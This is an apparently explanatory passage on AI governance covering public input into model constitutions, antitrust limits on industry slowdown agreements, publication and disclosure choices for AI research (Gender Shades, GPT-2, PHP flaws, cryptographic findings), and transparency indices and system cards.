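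The plan could also delay regulation in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles in place before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That order makes some sense, because a British law that differed from everyone else's might push developers to release their models elsewhere first. But if the G20 talks drag on, Britain will have neither the compact nor the law. Critics of industry ethics codes worry about this kind of delay, and here a government that wants regulation could cause it.

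### Asking ordinary people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had chosen. The experiment tested whether the public could supply the list instead. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

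The organizers recruited a sample of US adults that was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied the first few statements, and the participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or repetitive.

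Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The organizers then looked for statements that were popular in both groups, using a score called group-aware consensus. Apart from a small correction for statements with few votes, the score is the product of the groups' levels of agreement:

score = a₁ × a₂

where a₁ is the share of voters in the first group who agree with the statement and a₂ the share in the second.

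An invented example shows why they multiplied the groups' agreement rates. Suppose the first group has 800 people and the second has 200. Statement A is supported by 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 88% of all voters. Statement B is supported by 99% and 50%, or about 89% of all voters. A simple majority count would rank B slightly higher. But A scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B only 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50, because half of the smaller group does not support it. The method protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also tends to drop the questions on which people disagree most.

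The organizers merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form the training method requires. For example, a statement that the AI should not say racist things becomes an instruction to choose the less racist of two responses. During training, an AI model uses these principles to compare pairs of responses, and the model being trained is rewarded for producing the kind of response that is preferred.

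About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers measured, such as age, disability and religion. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused to answer.

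These are good results for a first attempt, and they are evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But they come from one sample in one country, and the researchers made many judgments about what to remove, merge and reword. Another team with the same votes might well have written a somewhat different constitution.

Anthropic chose the question and had no obligation to use the answer in a product, but it did use a small part of it. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to their constitution. Anthropic probably had nothing against disability rights before. Its staff had overlooked something, the public pointed it out, and the fix was easy, so the change was almost purely an information effect.

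In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to design and test ways of gathering democratic input on AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions the teams might ask people, such as how a chatbot should describe public figures, but said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". The teams found that public views can change often, so a company that consults people only once may soon be relying on outdated answers.

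Meta used an older method, deliberative polling, with the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on generative AI. Majorities thought that chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave in humanlike ways, provided that people were told. Meta had chosen the topic and was free to ignore the result. Following these answers would also have required little change from Meta, since they allowed what a chatbot company would want to do anyway, as long as it told people.

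Companies have continued such exercises since 2025. In August of that year, OpenAI published the views of more than 1,000 people around the world on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked several possible answers to the same prompt and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the answers the Model Spec would favor. It found broad agreement, adopted some changes where people differed from the document, and postponed or rejected others. This process comes closer to accountability than the earlier grants because outsiders can compare what people asked for with what OpenAI did, although OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

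The Stanford lab also organized a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and Oracle. The participants were members of the public in the United States and India. A shared forum makes it somewhat harder for one company to choose a question that makes it look good. Acting on the answer might also be easier if all the sponsors made the same change.

None of these exercises covered whether companies should build more powerful models, or how fast. They covered bias, manners and privacy, where a company can make concessions without losing much. A company would lose more by conceding on pace, and the best evidence of public opinion on that subject comes from outside polls, such as the Future of Life Institute's survey on superhuman AI. A company that wanted public input to constrain it would have to let someone else write the questions. It could also promise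 beforehand to adopt any proposal that a set share of every group supports, or else to publish its reasons for refusing.

### When rivals may agree to slow down

Even if AI companies all want to slow down, agreeing to do so may violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A pact among frontier developers to hold back new models for six months could look much like a limit on output, whatever its motive.

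A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an ethics code that forbade them to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that a profession could not overrule it by claiming that competition was harmful. AI developers who say that racing makes their products dangerous would be making a similar argument.

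On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case is difficult for the subscribers because the law forbids agreements, and executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A company may also slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in August. But even an unsuccessful suit could discourage dialogue. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their damages, so a cautious lawyer might well tell an executive to stop discussing the pace of AI development in front of rivals.

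Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman answered that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, depending on the work. Altman's point holds for sharing a method for testing models or warning each other about a security flaw, which competitors can usually do without restricting what anyone sells. An agreement on when to train or release the next model carries much more antitrust risk, but this kind of agreement would also lower C, the cost of caution to each company, the most.

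In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to release models can easily start discussing prices, or set safety requirements that only the largest of them can meet. Guidance is safer but protects the companies less. The Justice Department can already tell a company whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, but its answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing.

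Congress has previously reduced the legal risk of joint research without exempting companies from antitrust rules. Under a law first passed in 1984, companies that register a joint research venture with the government face single rather than triple damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. Judges must also weigh the venture's benefits against its harms. A similar arrangement for safety agreements could require companies to publish the terms, which would also reduce secrecy.

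Developers can also jointly lobby the government for a slowdown without a waiver, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims. If Congress then ordered every developer to wait, obeying would not be a conspiracy. So although antitrust law is a fair reason for companies not to agree on a pace among themselves, it doesn't justify opposing a law that would set one.

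## Publishing AI research

A company can publish a safety finding without its rivals' agreement, so publication raises far fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown. It also reaches people who wouldn't be invited to a summit, such as a student who spots a mistake in the method or an engineer at another company who has the same problem. But criminals and competitors can read the paper too, and a developer may have good or bad reasons to withhold it from them.

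### What publication can deliver

The most basic benefit of publishing AI research is that other people can check its claims. In 2018 IBM updated its software for guessing a person's gender from a photo and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only guesses its software made with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted them all. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who relied on IBM's would have expected about a fifth of the errors that Raji and Buolamwini found.

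Publication also spreads safety methods. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, argued that safety should not be a competitive advantage, because every developer needs it and none yet knows how to achieve it. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that no single organization can work everything out in time. A developer often loses little by sharing safety methods, and it may benefit if they prevent an accident at a rival that would have led to strict rules for all developers.

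Researchers can also use a paper to warn people about a danger before they meet it. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that defenders could study the threat and build tools against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the team published its code and later released the full model.

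Publishing AI research mainly helps people who already want a good outcome. A public test that names companies can also pressure those that would rather not fix a fault.

### What happened to the companies in a public audit

The best measurements of that pressure come from the Gender Shades audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender-guessing software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, on photos of members of parliament. They chose the photos to include enough women and enough people with darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018.

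Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then all three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
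|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The three named companies' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall, with no loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men. But Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

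Amazon and Kairos had access to the same paper as everyone else, and Kairos's chief executive had responded to it publicly. If information alone had been enough, their products should have improved too, so being named seems to have made a difference. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because none of them wanted to be last with a bad score.

The design can't prove this, however. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. They picked them partly for their market share, and companies with many customers might have fixed the fault anyway. Some may already have been working on it. With only five companies, one unusual product could also change the result.

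The results also cover only one task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 programs that check whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Because the first paper explained how to rebuild its test, a company could also have tuned its software to do well on that test alone.

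Responding to the audit was also fairly cheap. Fewer errors make a better product, so the cost C was low, and even mild embarrassment could exceed it. A company could lose much more by delaying its main product for six months in response to a paper. Cheap fixes can also harm other people. IBM later tried to deal with the problem by building a large collection of face photos, which it took from the website Flickr without the consent of the people shown.

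### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies advance notice because that is normal practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. When OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the reasoning behind this practice applies to AI research.

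Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds to an attacker's abilities with what it adds to a defender's. It adds little for attackers who could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Researchers often go further and justify publishing by arguing that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

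Published research helps attackers only if they can use it. Some papers contain everything a person needs to do harm, while others are useless to anyone without a large budget and years of training. Research meant for defense can also help attackers. For example, the design of a fake-text detector may help someone write fake text that it misses.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what a team releases. A new idea on its own is most useful to strong research groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and a trained model's weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

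A warning helps defenders only if they didn't already know of the danger. Its value then depends on how many people will look for a fix, whether one exists and how easily it can spread. The ease of spreading a fix explains much of the difference between fields. The maker of a program can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of many hotels and offices in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Nuclear research is an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

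Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses AI can exploit are often hard to fix, more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they include ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reason to trust familiar voices, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it, and using it on every call would require a great deal of surveillance.

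Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They based this on argument, not a count of cases. They left out every benefit unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and letting outsiders see what a laboratory is doing, so research that harms security on balance could still be worth publishing.

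AI has since changed one of their factors, the chance that attackers will find a result on their own. In April 2026, developers discussed this on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). One was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while a fix was under way. Another, in a reply in the same archive, called parallel discovery the biggest risk, because attackers can use the same models to find the same bugs. If they are right, secrecy will protect people for less time than it used to, but defenders will still need some time, and even a few days' head start may help them.

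### Openness, competition and open weights

Publication can also do harm even when no reader intends it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2017, when most leading developers still published freely. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he argued that openness about code, scientific ideas and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be whichever developer skipped every safety measure that would have delayed or weakened its system.

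Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend up to 12 months on safety tests without losing its lead. If it publishes enough research for the rival to close the gap to two months, it can spend only two. Publishing can therefore reduce the time available for safety tests even if nobody misuses the research.

Secrecy can make a race worse too, if each developer overestimates how close the others are. Bostrom did not recommend secrecy in general. He thought the near-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that openness might stop a small group from keeping AI's benefits to itself. He was most positive about openness on safety measures and on a developer's goals, which lets outsiders improve the safety work and supervise the plans. A developer could follow this advice by publishing how it tests a model but not how it made the model so capable. But safety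 research is sometimes hard to separate from work on capabilities. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

Releasing a model's weights is one of the most far-reaching forms of openness. Outsiders can then work with the model without the developer's permission and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release has usually done more good than harm, but they argue that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first.

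People who oppose publishing a model's weights argue mainly that the decision is irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards or train the model to be better at something harmful. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the fault have good reason not to. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a fix may exist but won't reach the users who matter most.

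Seger and colleagues suggested releasing models in stages, or giving researchers and auditors special access while the developer keeps the weights. This preserves some of the benefit of outside checking. But the company controls the access, so it can turn away critics or impose conditions on what they publish, which it can't do to researchers who have already downloaded the weights.

One company's caution also has limited effect if others release similar models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time, while the leading American developers were increasingly keeping the details of their best models secret.

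### GPT-2 and the 2019 debate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It then released those versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

The critics had a strong case on independent discovery. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version that summer to show that replication was easy and the delay therefore futile. Shevlane and Dafoe argued against this kind of reasoning that the most capable attackers are not the only ones to consider. Many people who might misuse a language model could not have built one, although those people no longer needed to once the students had published theirs.

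OpenAI had the stronger argument about whether openness would lead to fixes. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his team released a similar model, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for more openness, as in computer security. That would be convincing if readers could install software to recognize fake text. Instead, they had to become more suspicious of what they read, which is tiring and makes people doubt true reports as well.

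The delay in fully releasing GPT-2 did little good or harm, because the model wrote too poorly to be much of a threat. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was overestimating the model's abilities. The same reasoning might have been right for a stronger model, and trying a staged release on a harmless one was a fairly low-risk way to learn.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

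In this case a fix existed and a great many website operators had to be told to update, so nobody could reasonably have kept the flaws secret for good. The only choice was whom to tell and when. The usual practice is to prepare the fix quietly and then announce it to everyone at once, which gives defenders the longest head start.

But word leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

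The leak should not be considered harmless. The quick fixes and the restrictions on access may be why things went fairly well, and the restrictions kept people from using those sites. The episode suggests that plans for private disclosure should allow for a leak. If the fixes had been weeks away, the same rumor could have left most of the affected websites with no good option except to restrict access.

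### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and said the companies were withholding their methods. They had told the US government first, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

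The case for withholding is much stronger here than it was with GPT-2. Organizations can fix the problem by switching to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which experts designed to withstand future quantum computers and which these weaknesses don't affect. But the switch will take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the problem before almost anyone else, and they don't plan to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks may well need longer. If the methods had been published, attackers could have used them throughout that time.

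How long secrecy can last depends on who else can make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer or a well-funded government might too. Such groups also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. But defenders needed to know about the problem to have a reason to hurry. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards.

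Withholding the methods also prevents the public from checking the claim. After a US government briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Such confirmation is a reasonable substitute for publication, since the agency has the expertise to judge the work and no product to sell, but it doesn't tell ordinary users which of their systems are at risk. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply, though the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, 2026, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*).

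Anthropic had made the opposite decision in July, when it published weaknesses that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Outside experts could examine both, although the work involved was very different. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK result and see whether it works. Checking the AES result is subtler, because even if a computer had checked a proof, experts would still have to decide whether it proved the right statement.

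The two decisions are consistent with a policy of publishing when nobody is exposed and waiting when many people are. They would be more convincing if the companies set a date for publishing their methods, or a condition such as a certain share of networks having switched.

### How much companies publish

When a company doesn't publish its research, a comparable danger is usually not the reason. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They posted the results in July 2026 on bioRxiv, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces a news report from the journal *Science* about the study.

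The team counted papers on which a company researcher was the first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. It found 2,077, about a third of them preprints. More than half of the 317 companies had none, and all 317 together accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more of these papers.

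Ioannidis asked how anyone can judge whether the companies' claims are real without scientific documentation. In 2015, he was the first to publicly criticize the lack of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology turned out to rest on fraudulent data. But a lack of papers isn't in itself a sign of fraud, because many unicorns mainly build products on other companies' models and may have little research to report.

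The count also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told *Science* that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify and build on its work. The study therefore shows that these companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but it does not measure how much they keep secret. It also does not cover Google DeepMind or Meta, which are not private startups.

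The evidence about Google DeepMind comes mainly from its own staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage saying that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute.

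Google has a commercial reason to be cautious about publishing. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI and others built competing products on it. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies have learned that they gain little by disclosing technical advances, as Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told *Science*. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

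Secrecy can drive away good researchers, however, because they like to publish. Bostrom noted that papers let researchers show their ability to future employers, which gives a company a selfish reason to be open. Carlini left DeepMind because it had become much harder to get papers approved. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports the data company Zeki's finding that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

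The publication rules probably explain only part of this decline. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these companies publishes everything it learns. Carlini was confident that Anthropic would publish safety research, but expected it not to disclose how it trains its best models.

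The topics companies study matter as much as how often they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had contributed to 383 of them, and six leading American universities to 795. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities, so other scientists were using the companies' safety research.

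But most of the companies' papers dealt with testing and adjusting a model before its release. Only 4% covered the high-stakes problems after release that the researchers had listed, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and false answers. The share was slightly higher at the universities, at 6%. The figures are somewhat rough, because the team used an OpenAI model to sort the papers and searched only titles and abstracts for these subjects.

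Companies and universities probably neglect these problems for different reasons. A company that studies whether its chatbot manipulates customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. A university faces less legal risk but lacks the data, since only the company can see what users asked, how the chatbot answered and what went wrong. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give outside researchers structured access to this information, and want companies that do so to receive some legal protection. They consider model cards too limited for this purpose.

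### Why conference papers have become more open

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share that both provided code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%.

They also estimated how many of the results other researchers could reproduce. An earlier study had succeeded with 86% of papers that shared both code and data, and with 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers belonged to the first group and 27% to the second, which gives

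0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody repeated these experiments and the two success rates come from only 7 and 15 papers. The increase in sharing is better established, although the team counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, whether or not the code worked.

Four of the five conferences introduced author checklists covering such details, and the fifth encouraged a statement on reproducibility. Coakley and colleagues looked at seven kinds of documentation at each conference and found that improvement sped up in only 15 of the 35 combinations of conference and documentation type, about as many as expected by chance. Most of the progress had begun before the checklists. Researchers seem to have become more open because their colleagues came to expect it, though sharing also has less room to accelerate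 once most researchers already do it.

Companies could be becoming more secretive despite these results, because conference papers don't include work that companies decide not to submit. The share of papers with at least one industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, though since 2018 these papers have tended to be better documented than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge and whose code they can easily share. So published AI research has become easier to check, but it probably includes less of what the leading companies know.

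### Telling secrecy for safety from secrecy for profit

Outsiders can often learn something about a company's reasons for withholding a paper by looking at whom it warned and when the secrecy ended. The researchers who found the PHP flaws reported them so that they could be fixed, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. A company that keeps a result secret for commercial reasons has nobody it needs to warn. When the reason is safety, how long the secrecy lasts should depend on how many people have installed a fix or how strong the available defenses are. The reported embargo at DeepMind lasted six months whatever the paper was about, which suits a company that wants a head start over its competitors.

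Whether to publish a paper also depends on its subject. A method for breaking widely used cryptography would help attackers, which is a good safety reason to withhold it. A finding that a company's model performs worse than a rival's mainly helps customers. A study of a chatbot's security flaws is a harder case, because it could both help attackers and embarrass the company. The company could send the details privately to developers of similar products and publish a summary of how serious the problem is.

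Commercial secrecy isn't always bad for safety. If Bostrom is right about competition, a company that hides a more efficient way to train models may slow the race, even if it only wants to make money. The public loses most when companies hide safety methods and evidence of harm, because rivals repeat avoidable mistakes and customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one.

A company that says it is withholding a paper for safety reasons is currently unlikely to be contradicted unless its own staff speak up, as they did at DeepMind. An independent body could reduce this problem by reading withheld research in confidence, much as Britain's cybersecurity agency assessed the cryptographic findings. Coakley and colleagues propose a simpler rule, under which researchers should normally share their code and data and should have to state why if they can't. Companies could also apply this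 rule to whole papers.

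## What companies disclose about their models

A company that publishes few research papers may still publish a long document about each product. Developers release these documents, called system cards, with many of their main models. Since 2023, a group of academics has scored how much companies disclose in these and other documents. In the condition C < p × S, disclosure should raise p, the chance that outsiders notice careless conduct or a broken promise, but only if the company includes the facts that matter and somebody reads them.

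### What a system card contains

Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, structured summary of what a model is for and how well it works. A system card usually covers more, including the safeguards around the model in the finished product. It typically reports how the model did on tests of ability, which dangers the developer looked for, what it found and what it did in response. Some cards also briefly describe the training data and include results from outside testers.

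The developer's own staff write the card. At OpenAI, David Robinson led this work until he resigned in October 2026. Staff know the model best, but their employer wants to release it and makes the final decision on what they publish. The company also chooses which outsiders may test the model early.

How much a company discloses in a card can change from one model to the next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares how two OpenAI cards cover the enforcement of the company's rules for users. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that human reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and that it might warn, suspend or ban a user. In the card for o3, a later model, OpenAI wrote much less about enforcement, mentioning that the model can refuse to create an image if a request may break the rules. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether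 OpenAI had reduced its enforcement or only described it in less detail.

Readers also have to take most of the test results on trust. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues examined, 12 published results on their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests, and only IBM did so for tests of risk. None disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data, although such overlap can inflate a model's score. Just three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence on whether their safeguards worked.

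Outsiders can run their own tests on a model once it is on sale, and they sometimes find a fault that the model card left out. But they usually can't test the version from before the developer added safeguards, and they can't know about tests that the company ran and didn't report.

Some developers publish model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. *MÖVE* (2026), which sets out a way of evaluating language models for the German public sector, points out that when documentation is poor, organizations that adopt a model have to judge its risks themselves. A town council, for example, is unlikely to do this as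 well as the developer could have.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use as a base for their own products. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities first published it in October 2023. The index lists 100 facts, called indicators, and gives a company one point for each one it has made public.

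In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data, labor and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterward, for example who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it discloses security incidents.

The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each to write a report covering every indicator. Seven agreed and had at least four weeks to do it. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six other companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They and an AI agent searched company websites, model cards and papers for the information.

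Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Every company received its draft scores and could dispute them or supply more information. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 indicators at this stage and gained nearly ten points.

A score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because they supplied facts that outsiders could not have found, though companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general.

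The index measures what a company discloses, not how well it behaves. A developer can earn the same point for disclosing what it pays the people who write its training examples whether it pays them well or badly. The researchers also can't look inside a company to confirm what it tells them.

### What the scores show

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues round down to 40. The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The table gives some of the companies' scores.

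| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made some others stricter. A company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

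The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and all scored badly. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of roughly 6 points. The overall average fell 17 points, mostly because the 2025 edition scored different companies.

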